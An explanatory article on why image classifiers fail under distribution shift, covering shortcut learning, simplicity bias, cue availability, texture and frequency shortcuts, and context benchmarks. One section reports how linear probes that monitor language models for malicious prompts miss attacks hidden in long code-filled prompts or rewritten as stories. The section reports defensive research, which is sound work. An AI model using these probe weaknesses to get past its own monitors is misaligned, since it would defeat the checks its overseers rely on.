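# Domain-specific perceptual categories and distribution shift in classifiers

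## What does it mean for a learned category to be domain-specific?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as the species of the animal in a photograph. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match labels that people have attached to a large set of examples. These examples come from a particular source, such as one hospital's scanners, one set of wildlife cameras, or one collection of web pages. A domain is a source of inputs with its own statistics. A learned category is domain-specific if the part of the classifier that responds to it picks out the intended things in some domains but not in others. The usual example is a classifier that recognizes cows well in photographs of pastures but poorly in photographs of beaches.

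Applying this definition requires someone to decide what the category is intended to include and which domains count. For example, a photograph classifier that fails on pencil drawings has a domain-specific category if it is meant to handle drawings, but the failure is hardly a fault if it isn't.

### From input to label

Modern image classifiers work in stages. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact notation for them. An image x is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. An encoder ψ, which is a neural network, turns the grid into a shorter list of numbers ψ(x), the feature vector. A last layer f computes one score per category from that list, usually as a weighted sum. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of category k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all categories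 j, where z_k is the score of k. If the only categories are "cow" and "camel", with scores of 2 and 0, the probability of "cow" is about 0.88. The probabilities always add up to one over the listed categories, so this classifier will label even a photograph of a bicycle as a cow or a camel.

A cue is a property of the input that provides evidence about the category, such as an animal's outline, the texture of its hide or the grass under its feet. A feature detector is a unit in the network, or a direction in the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), that responds to some pattern in the input. Ordinary training rewards only right answers, so if a detector for grass makes the right label more probable on the training photographs, its weight grows, just as the weight of a detector for horns would.

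Developers check the result on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that they kept back from training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, spell out how little such a check promises: it supports a claim about average performance on future data from the training distribution, and no claim about any other. A toy experiment makes the reason plain. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images the stars always sat at top right or bottom left and the moons at top left or bottom right, and the stars were also larger. So at least three rules fit the data, one about shape, one about the number of white pixels and one about position, and all three pass a held-out test from the same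 source. The network had picked up position. Once the stars and moons no longer kept to their corners, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. (Geirhos and colleagues' word for a rule of this sort is a shortcut.)

The rule a network learns can be nearly accidental. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks with the same recipe, changing only the random seed, and found that models with equal held-out scores behaved differently on tests designed to probe them under other conditions. A new domain can also look much like the old one. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) describes how researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled photographs, by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% across dozens of models, with no obvious change in what the pictures showed.

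### Three forms of distribution shift

P(x, y) is the joint probability of input x occurring with label y. Distribution shift is any difference in this probability between two sources, so that P₁(x, y) ≠ P₂(x, y). The joint probability can be factored as P(y | x)P(x) or as P(x | y)P(y). In the standard forms of shift, one factor changes while the other stays fixed, as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes.

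Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not how they are labelled, so P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x) while P₁(y | x) = P₂(y | x). Suppose a classifier learns from a wildlife camera's daytime frames and then receives infrared frames shot at night. The pictures look different, but the correct label for a picture of a zebra is still "zebra".

Prior probability shift, or label shift, is a change in how common the classes are: P₁(y) ≠ P₂(y) while P₁(x | y) = P₂(x | y). The same classifier moves from a reserve with equal numbers of zebra and wildebeest to one where zebra outnumber wildebeest ten to one, and each species looks as it did before. Clear pictures cause no trouble. A dark blur that both species produce equally often deserved even odds in the first reserve, though, and in the second it deserves a probability of about 0.91 for zebra. (Groh's list of formulas holds P(y | x) fixed here instead.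 On that version the classes can become more or less common only because the inputs have changed, and the shift collapses into the covariate kind.)

In concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but their labels change, so P₁(x) = P₂(x) while P₁(y | x) ≠ P₂(y | x). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes it as a change in the class boundaries, as when someone changes the threshold above which a measurement counts as positive. If one survey counts deer as adults from twelve months and the next from eighteen, some of the same photographs will be labeled differently.

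Groh thinks most real shifts are mixtures, and that seems right. Which formula fits a shift also depends on what x stands for. If x is the whole photograph, a cow on the beach is an example of covariate shift, because beach scenes have become more frequent but a cow on sand is still a cow. If x is only the ground under the animal, P(y | x) has changed, because sand used to go with camels and now goes with cows too. A classifier that relies on the ground faces this second change even though no labeller has changed their mind about which animals are cows.

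### Three ways for a category to fail

The formulas describe data, so explaining why a given classifier fails also requires considering the cue and the detector, which can go wrong in quite different ways.

One possibility is that the cue no longer goes with the class, even though the detector may still work perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals, the token helped predict pneumonia, but it was no help at a new hospital. Animal photographs offer many opportunities for the same failure. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports a test on images of loggerhead turtles in which random noise covered only a background feature.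 The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, fell by 73.8 points from 96.9%, and that of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and captions, fell by 53.8 points from 84.6%. The noise may have disrupted more than that one feature, but drops this large would be hard to explain if the classifiers relied on the turtle alone.

A detector can also stop responding properly to a cue that is still present and still associated with the class. A zebra has stripes at night as well as by day, but a detector tuned during training to crisp black and white edges may respond only weakly to the blurred grey stripes in an infrared frame, even though a person could still make them out.

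Accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell these two failures apart, and the CounterAnimals dataset shows how easy it is to blame the wrong one. It divides photographs of 45 kinds of animal into a set with common backgrounds (polar bears on snow) and a set with rarer ones (polar bears on dirt). CLIP scores 15.0 points lower on the second set, but a good part of that gap must come from something other than the background, because 8.5 points remained after Rubinstein and colleagues cut the animals out and placed them on grey. They suspect that the animals in the second set are harder to recognise. Even the 6.5 points that disappeared may not all be due to the background, because the procedure also cropped and enlarged each animal.

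The remaining possibility is that the category has no settled application in the new domain. A classifier with the categories "dog" and "wolf", used in a region where the two interbreed, will produce a probability for every hybrid. There may be no fact that makes this probability right or wrong, because the people who chose the categories never considered hybrids. A related problem arises in measuring concept shift, which compares the labels of the same input in two domains. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that this comparison is ill-defined where the domains share no inputs. It proposes using optimal transport to match inputs across the domains and then comparing labels within the matched pairs, but the resulting number cannot settle whether a hybrid is a dog. In practice, a lack of shared inputs is often harmless. For example,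 daytime and night frames never coincide, but "zebra" applies to the same animals in both.

The distinction matters because the fixes differ. If a grass detector responds correctly to grass, the fix is to make the classifier rely on it less. Adding infrared frames to the training set might well fix a stripe detector. More images of the hybrids won't help until someone decides how to label them. One can usually identify the case with a modest labelled sample from the new domain, by checking whether the cue still predicts the label and whether the detector still responds to the cue. If the labellers disagree with each other, the problem is probably the category itself.

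### Scene context is not the same as domain

Scene context is what surrounds an object within an image, such as the water under a duck or the road beside a car. The domain is where the image came from. A classifier can depend on scene context without having domain-specific categories, or vice versa. People often confuse scene context with domain because images from different sources tend to show objects in different surroundings.

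Nearly every image classifier uses scene context to some degree. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tests 35 models on ordinary photographs and on the same objects against neutral backgrounds, and finds that accuracy drops by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points without the natural background. Six of the models were also tested on backgrounds with the object missing, and they still named the absent object 13.3% of the time on average. If using context were enough to make a category domain-specific, the term would apply to nearly every classifier and would do little to distinguish between them.

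*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognises waterbirds 88.3% of the time against water but only 70.1% of the time against land, so it uses the background as well as the bird. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) finds that CLIP models are more robust than other ImageNet classifiers to six of ten kinds of visual variation, including shape, texture and colour, but follow the same trend as the others when the background changes. Classifiers that are similarly sensitive to background can therefore differ considerably in their robustness to other changes. This is only partial evidence about domains, because all ten kinds of variation occur within ImageNet, and CLIP was less robust than the others to two of them (pose and partial view).

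Wildlife cameras offer a closer match to a change of domain, since each site has its own light, vegetation and angle. *Context R-CNN* (Beery, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that classifies the animals in one frame using other frames from the same camera, taken over a period of up to a month. The extra frames need no labels, so the method works at cameras that were not in its training data. On images from the Serengeti, it beat a single-frame detector by 17.9% in mean average precision, a standard score for finding and naming objects. This context is spread over time rather than over one picture, but in both cases relying on surroundings does harm only where they stop going with the class. A duck classifier may use water as a cue if ducks sit on water in every domain that matters.

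A category can be domain-specific in a way that changing the background doesn't reveal. Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks rely so heavily on texture that they classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Suppose a cat detector responds only to fur texture. Its response stays the same if we cut the cat out of its photograph and paste it onto snow, sand or plain grey, so it passes any test of scene context. But it fails completely on a pencil sketch of a cat, which has no fur texture.

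### Detectors that guard other models

Domain-specificity matters for security because developers now use small classifiers to monitor large models. A common design is the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and flags, for example, that a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Probes take little compute, and developers may come to trust them on inputs unlike any in their tests. Malicious users can also choose the kind of input they send.

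Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones across 18 datasets. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.997, where AUC is the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested on the missing one, the AUC was 0.912. Several of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could score well by detecting a dataset's style, and a separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. The drop in AUC is what we would expect if the probe had used this cue, although the classifier's result proves only that the cue was available. Datasets with both kinds of prompt also showed a drop.

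In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested a linear probe that averages its score over all the words of a prompt. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks inside very long prompts full of computer code. The probe failed on the long prompts because averaging over hundreds of thousands of harmless words almost erased the effect of the malicious request on the score. A probe that instead takes the highest average over short stretches of text missed only 3.03% of the long attacks, also without training on long prompts. However, it missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

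## Why does training produce detectors that fail in other domains?

### When the spurious cue is the better cue

Suppose a classifier is trained to tell cows from camels on equal numbers of photographs of each. It can use two cues. The background (grass or sand) indicates the right animal in 95% of the photographs, and the animal's shape, as far as the classifier can make it out, does so in 90%. Within each class the two cues are independent, so a cow with a hidden outline is no more likely than any other cow to be standing on sand.

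The best way to combine independent cues is to add their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability p has log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives 2.94 for the background and 2.20 for shape. When both cues point to "cow", the total is 5.14, or a probability of 0.994. When the background points to "cow" and the shape to "camel", the difference is about 0.75 in favour of "cow", or a probability of 0.68. The best rule therefore follows the background whenever the two cues conflict, and shape affects only the classifier's confidence.

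Now swap the backgrounds, so that 95% of cows stand on sand and 95% of camels on grass.

| Background cue | Shape cue | Share of training photographs | Share after the swap | Answer of the best training rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | 4.5% | right |
| right | wrong | 9.5% | 0.5% | right |
| wrong | right | 4.5% | 85.5% | wrong |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | 9.5% | wrong |

The rule scores 95% in training and 5% after the swap, while a rule that used only shape would have scored 90% both times. This failure can occur without any mistake in learning, because no other rule based on these two cues does better on the training domain. A held-out test would confirm the 95%, and more photographs from the same source would only give more precise estimates of the two cues' accuracies. Another cue from the animal itself would help. If the classifier could also read the coat, independently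 and with 90% accuracy, shape and coat would have a combined weight of 4.39, enough to override the background whenever they agreed.

The background rule is a clear example of a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts partly to the data and partly to discriminative learning, which rewards any feature that separates the classes without requiring the classifier to model what a cow looks like (generative classifiers do have to learn such a model). They also doubt that larger datasets will remove the opportunity for shortcuts, since cows do spend most of their time on grass. Animals take shortcuts too. In one experiment they describe, rats seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart colours they could barely see, but the experimenters eventually discovered that the rats were smelling the paint.

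*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of "shortcut", and argues that calling a feature a shortcut always involves comparing it with another.

### When the core cue is perfect

The calculation above depends on shape being right only 90% of the time, but in most photographs of cows, the animal is plainly a cow. Networks still use the background in practice, even though it would add nothing if shape always gave the right answer. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) set out to explain why in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

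They first ruled out the easier explanations by using only tasks that ought to be simple. In these tasks, the core cue predicts the label perfectly and has the same distribution in every domain. Within each class, the spurious cue is independent of the core cue. It takes only two values in training, +B and −B, and the classifier receives it as a separate input, so the classifier doesn't have to disentangle the two cues. One such task used handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. A linear classifier received each digit as 50,000 random features, enough to separate the classes perfectly, plus one number that represented the background colour. The researchers varied how often this number agreed with the label in training, and made it always disagree at test. Test accuracy fell as the correlation in training grew stronger.

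This is odd, because an even simpler version of the task shows no such failure. Write the label y as +1 or −1, let the core cue equal y, and let the spurious cue equal yB in most examples and −yB in the rest. The data then consist of just four points. A maximum-margin classifier is the one that separates the classes with the widest gap, or equivalently the one with the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. (Given unlimited time, gradient descent on separable data approaches this solution.) Here it must satisfy

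w_core + B·w_spurious ≥ 1 for the majority,
w_core − B·w_spurious ≥ 1 for the minority.

The minimum-norm solution is w_core = 1 and w_spurious = 0. This holds whether the minority is half of the data or a single image of a cow on sand, because the margin depends on where the points lie, not on how many there are.

Real examples of a class are more spread out than this, and a classifier needs larger weights to fit more of them. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this growth on digits and on CIFAR-10 but did not derive it. They suspect that larger samples simply contain more hard cases. The consequence is what they call a geometric skew. Let w_all be the smallest set of core-cue weights that fits the whole training set, and w_min the smallest set that fits only the minority (cows on sand and camels on grass). Because the minority is small, w_min is much smaller than w_all. A classifier could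 ignore the background and pay the full price of w_all. It is cheaper to let the background take care of the majority and use modest core weights to deal with the minority, and so that is the maximum-margin solution. With B = 1, the informal version of their theorem puts bounds on the weight of the spurious cue:

1 − 2√(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖) ≤ w_spurious ≤ ‖w_all‖ / ‖w_min‖ − 1

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. If the minority needs only a hundredth of the weight that the full set needs, w_spurious is at least 0.8. A training example that scored exactly 1 would then lose at least 1.6 when its background flipped, and end up on the wrong side. If the two lengths are nearly equal, the upper bound pushes w_spurious towards zero.

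The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues found failures in neural networks that fit the same explanation. They drew a line on each CIFAR-10 image, in a colour that matched the class in half of the training images. Accuracy fell by 10% or more when the colours stopped matching. In another experiment, they tinted 18,000 photographs of cats and dogs, making nearly all of them bluish and about 20 greenish, with no relation between tint and animal. Accuracy fell by 20% or more when every test photograph was greenish. Their explanation is that the difference between the blue and green channels also contains a usable copy of the picture, and this copy changes sign when the tint changes. The photographs therefore contained a spurious cue, although nobody looking at them would have noticed it. Accuracy fell less when the greenish share was raised to 10%.

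They also tried a task without images, predicting a person's level of obesity from features such as height, weight and habits. They sampled the training data so that use of public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The maximum-margin classifier scored 99.5% on test cases where transport agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed. On the original data, where transport and obesity were barely related, it had made no errors.

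### Why gradient descent is slow to drop a spurious cue

In practice, training stops long before it reaches the maximum-margin solution. This causes a further problem, which Nagarajan and colleagues call statistical skew, even in the four-point task, where the maximum-margin solution ignores the background completely.

At the start of training, all examples have about the same loss and pull on the weights about equally. If a fraction p of them has the matching background, the first step moves the spurious weight in proportion to pB − (1 − p)B, which is (2p − 1)B. For p = 0.95 this is 0.9B, nearly as large a push as a perfect cue of the same size would get. As the loss falls, so do the later steps. With B = 1 and an exponential loss, the weights at time t have an exact form:

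w_core = ½[ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]
w_spurious = ½[ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

The spurious weight rises towards a limit of ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.95 the limit is 1.47, half of the background's log-odds in the cow and camel calculation. The background's relative influence shrinks only because the core weight keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of time. The ratio of spurious to core weight is 0.37 at t = 100, 0.18 at t = 10,000 and still 0.11 at t = 1,000,000.

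In this toy task the ratio never reaches 1, so reversing the background changes an answer only if the new domain also makes the background cue stronger or the core cue weaker. At t = 100, a reversed background would have to be about 2.7 times as strong as in training to change an answer. A mild statistical skew may therefore go unnoticed until the classifier is used in a domain with especially green grass.

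To find the same effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues had to separate it from the geometric skew. They made two copies of each of 30,000 digit images, one with a matching background and one with an opposing background. They then repeated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Repetition adds no new points, so it leaves the geometry unchanged. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the background than networks trained on the balanced one, and the same happened with coloured lines on CIFAR-10 images. Even the balanced CIFAR-10 set did not produce a fully robust network, which the researchers take as a hint of other causes specific to neural networks. Their claim that the two skews fully explain the failure holds only for linear models on these easy tasks.

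### Simple cues crowd out complex ones

In those tasks the core cue was as easy to read as the spurious one, but the outline of a cow is much harder to compute than the colour of the ground. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made this difference precise by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use a cue as accurately as possible. If all positive examples have high values and all negative examples have low ones, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the scale, it needs four.

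The researchers built datasets with one simple cue and many complex cues, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which cues a trained network used, they shuffled the values of a cue across examples, which breaks its link with the label, and measured how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones. The score fell to 0.5, the level of guessing, when they shuffled the simple cue, but stayed at a perfect 1.0 when they shuffled all the complex cues together, even with 249 of them. The networks were able to learn the complex cues, and did so when the researchers removed the simple one.

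A version with pictures gave the same result. Each image in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset has a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. Shah and colleagues then changed the data so that the simple cue predicted the label 95% of the time and each complex cue always predicted it. Fully connected networks still followed the simple cue and scored about 95% on test data, although they could have scored 100% by using a complex cue. These networks ignored the better predictors, unlike the classifier in the cow and camel calculation, which relied on the background because it was the better predictor.

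It is less certain how general this effect is. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define it rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. They also point out that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because it is hard to define a feature in ordinary photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to MNIST-CIFAR with a spectral method that treats the top-ranked components as the most important features, and reports that networks do use the photograph with this method. If that result holds up, ordinary training causes networks to ignore the complex cue entirely, and other procedures can avoid this.

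The amount of training data also affects which cue a network learns. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible, counting both the rule and the corrections for labels it gets wrong. A cue that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits of correction per example, and a perfect cue needs none. If the rule for the perfect cue takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it gives a shorter total description only after about 35,000 examples. Without the simple cue, the complex cue would save a full bit per example and shorten the description after 10,000. A network may therefore have enough data to learn a complex cue on its own but too little to switch to it from a simple one, which may partly explain what happened to Shah and colleagues' networks. The theory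 also predicts that less data is sometimes better, because a small dataset can keep a network from learning a complex but unreliable cue. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks on a semi-synthetic benchmark learned features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

### A cue's availability

A cue might be easy for a network to use because it is simple or because it is large. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

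Their synthetic data let them vary how predictive a cue is separately from how much of the input it makes up. Each example has a core cue and a shortcut cue, both drawn from bell curves whose centres depend on the class. Moving the centres further apart makes a cue more predictive. The researchers then write each cue into a list of 100 numbers along its own random direction, multiplied by an amplification factor. A larger factor makes the cue a larger part of the input but adds no information about the label, so a statistically optimal classifier would rescale the cue and give the same labels as before. To measure bias, they had the trained network and the optimal classifier label the same 900 points, and calculated how much more the network's labels followed the shortcut. The scale runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a network whose labels follow the shortcut as much as the optimal classifier's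 do.

When the core cue and the shortcut were each right 90% of the time, networks relied more on whichever was more amplified. With enough amplification, they relied more on that cue even when it was the worse predictor. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core cue, deeper networks were more biased toward it. Linear models showed relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create it.

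Hermann and colleagues also analyse very wide two-layer networks theoretically. Let a be a cue's amplification and μ the distance of its class centres from zero, in standard deviations. A network of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged) is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product a·μ. A linear network's sensitivity does not depend on amplification in this way. For cues with predictivities of 85% and 90%, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28, so the ReLU network is more sensitive to the less predictive cue once that cue's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The proof uses several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth-order derivative, so I would not read much into the exact threshold, though the direction of the effect agrees with the experiments.

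In pictures, the natural counterpart of amplification is the area a cue covers. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square drawn at random positions. The colour of each shape carried one of two cues. The network favoured the larger shape, and when the circle's availability was four times the square's, it favoured the circle even though the circle was the worse predictor. A cow usually covers less of a picture than the field around it, so a network may favour the field in the same way.

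The effect also appeared in photographs of birds against land and water. Although the bird itself predicted the label 99% of the time, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would have as the researchers made the background more predictive in training. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on these birds. For realistic datasets, where nobody has set the amplification by hand, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes measuring a feature's availability based on how quickly a network would learn to predict it.

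A toy model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines a cue's predictivity and strength in one condition. The core cue always matches the label and has strength β_c, while the spurious cue matches it with probability α and has strength β_s. A linear model learns to favour the spurious cue when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. The spurious cue must therefore be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core cue if it matches the label 95% of the time, and more than twice as strong if it matches 75% of the time. The same factor, 2α − 1, sets the first training step in Nagarajan and colleagues' four-point task.

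The training algorithm can also affect how well a detector works in other domains. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, with Muon, a newer method that learns different features at a more even pace. The task was to classify digits in images that also contained a spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD produced the more robust network because it concentrated on the dominant cue, which was the digit. When the pixel was bright enough to be the dominant cue, Muon did better because it learned the digit alongside the pixel.

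### Features that do not predict the label at all

Every explanation so far involves a cue that correlates with the class in the training data. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that networks also learn features unrelated to the label, and that these can stop a good detector from working.

CLIP and similar models perform well under distribution shift, so Zhang and colleagues first trained new networks of the same design to reproduce such a model's feature vectors on images from the training domain. They used six teacher models and eight datasets. The students closely matched their teachers' accuracy on the training domain. But on the ImageNet-based datasets, they closed only about half of the gap between ordinary networks and the teachers in effective robustness (accuracy under shift beyond what accuracy on the training domain predicts). They closed even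 less of it on wildlife camera images and on DomainNet, which includes several styles of picture. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the shortfall, because any in the teacher's features should have harmed both teacher and student.

The proposed mechanism depends on how a ReLU unit learns. Suppose a unit responds to cows, and half of the cow photographs and half of the camel photographs have a reddish tint. The unit learns only from images that activate it, and nearly all of those show cows. Each one strengthens the unit's weights for whatever the image contains, including the tint. Camel photographs would push the tint weights the other way and cancel this out, but they rarely activate the unit, so they have almost no effect. If the unit is active for 99% of cows and 1% of camels, about 98% of the push towards the tint remains. In a linear network, the two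 pushes cancel because every image contributes.

The tint does no harm as long as it stays as common as it was. If the new domain shifts the feature the opposite way, say towards blue, the input to the cow unit falls. Once that input drops below zero, the unit outputs nothing, even when the picture clearly shows a cow. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their model a two-layer ReLU network reaches almost zero error on the training domain but keeps a substantial error on the shifted one. This happens even though the core features predict the label perfectly and the background features are uncorrelated with it. The infrared zebra may be an example, since its stripes still mark it as a zebra but the stripe detector barely responds.

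The proof assumes that many background features all shift in the harmful direction at once, which is a severe test. The evidence from deep networks is more indirect. When the researchers padded CIFAR-10 images with red pixels unrelated to the class, visualisations of the network's learned features visibly changed colour. Units in the student networks also distinguished less sharply between classes on shifted images, as expected if features are contaminated. But the imitation experiment also has a simpler explanation. The students saw their teachers' answers only on images from the training domain, and many functions that agree on those images disagree on others. Contamination may determine which of these functions a student learns, but the shortfall alone does not show this.

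### Texture bias and frequency shortcuts in recent models

The best-known example of a cue that networks overuse is texture. The standard test uses cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score, shape bias, as the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. This excludes answers that match neither, so a network that names the shape in 20 of 1,000 images and the texture in another 20 scores 0.5, the same as a network that names each in 400. The images can also be faulty, because transferring a texture sometimes copies parts of the outline of the object it came from.

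In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppress shape, texture or colour and measure how much performance suffers, rather than forcing a choice between cues. They conclude that convolutional networks, the older standard design, rely mainly on local shape, such as short stretches of contour, and have no inherent preference for texture. Newer designs and training methods substantially reduce this reliance on local shape. The two kinds of test measure different things, since a network may need local contours to do well and still follow texture when the two conflict in an artificial image. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) finds that standard image encoders still mostly follow texture on conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, while encoders trained with guidance from language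 shift markedly towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues also found that the cues models rely on vary with the subject matter. Models for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, models for medical images emphasised colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. This pattern fits better with the idea that models learn whichever cues are predictive and available in a given domain than with a general texture bias built into neural networks.

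Cues can also be described by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. A classifier uses a frequency shortcut when it relies heavily on a few of these patterns. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) recounts an early result by Jo and Bengio, who found that filtering the frequencies of the training images alone severely damaged test performance.

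*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) looks for these shortcuts in six fields where fine, repeated patterns matter more than whole objects, including tissue slides, textiles and land use. Networks based most of their decisions on a few low-frequency components, although the higher frequencies predicted the class better. The pattern that Hermann and colleagues produced in synthetic data also occurs in these real images. Lowering the resolution increased the networks' reliance on low frequencies, and changing the colour space did not remove it.

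Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet, so using a transformer does not prevent them. Most of these shortcuts corresponded to texture. They were associated with good performance on shifted test sets that kept the texture of the original photographs, and with poor performance on renditions, which show the same objects in other styles. A benchmark containing only texture-preserving shifts could therefore give a high robustness score to a model whose cat detector fails on sketches.

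## How is dependence on context measured in image models?

### New cameras and new hospitals

The most direct test of a classifier is to collect labelled images in a new place and see how far its accuracy falls. Wildlife cameras, or camera traps, suit this test well because each one stays in one spot and no photographer frames the animal. For *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona gathered images from twenty camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained models on images from a handful of locations, then tested them on detecting and classifying animals at new locations. The models performed poorly there, especially the classifiers.

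A result like this shows that something about the new locations causes errors, but many things change from one camera to the next. *WildIng* (2026) lists what makes these photographs hard to classify: poor light at night, motion blur, vegetation in front of the animal, and animals so close to the lens that perspective distorts them. If a new site has more of these problems, accuracy will fall even for a model that doesn't use the background. The species can also change. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) deliberately combines a new region with a different set of species. A classifier can't identify a species that is missing from its list of labels, so some errors in that test have nothing to do with context. Scoring only the species found in both regions would remove these errors.

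Medical researchers run the same kind of test across hospitals. The pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise the hospital comes from *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). Scanners, patients and disease rates all change at once between hospitals, so a drop in performance at a new hospital is as hard to interpret as a drop at a new camera.

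The score at the old hospitals can also mislead. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 30% of the scans from the first show pneumonia but only 5% of those from the second. A classifier that recognises only the hospital, and gives every scan from the first one the same higher score, reaches an AUC of about 0.72 on the combined scans. Within either hospital its AUC is exactly 0.5, because all the scans there get the same score. Computing the AUC separately for each hospital would expose this shortcut without any new data.

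### Unusual photographs from a familiar source

Dependence on context can also be measured within a single dataset, using photographs whose surroundings are misleading. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) does this with COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined and named the objects. An extension of COCO adds labels for materials such as grass, road and sky. The task is to decide whether a given kind of object is present. A hard positive shows the object in an unusual context, such as a cow with no grass around it. A hard negative shows the usual context without the object, such as a street with no cars.

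To find these pictures automatically, one needs a definition of "usual context", and Madras and Zemel tried two. One is based on co-occurrence and size. For an object Y and a possible context cue C, they calculate

A(C, Y) = E[Area(C) − Area(Y) | Y = 1]

which is how much more of the picture C covers than Y does, averaged over training pictures that contain Y. If the result is above 0.05, C counts as a context cue for Y. This picks out road for cars, dining tables for bowls and grass for cows. A picture is a hard positive if it contains the object but every one of its context cues covers less than a set area, and a hard negative if it lacks the object but at least one cue covers more.

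The other definition uses the gist of the scene. Each COCO picture comes with five captions, which a language model turns into lists of numbers. Madras and Zemel average the five lists for each picture and compare the result with the average for all training pictures that contain the object. A picture that contains the object but differs greatly from that average is a hard positive.

The two definitions often give different results. A photograph of cows standing on pavement is a hard positive by co-occurrence, because there is no grass, but not by gist, because the picture is still mainly about cows. A photograph of several white cows on a grassy field behind a giraffe is hard by gist but not by co-occurrence.

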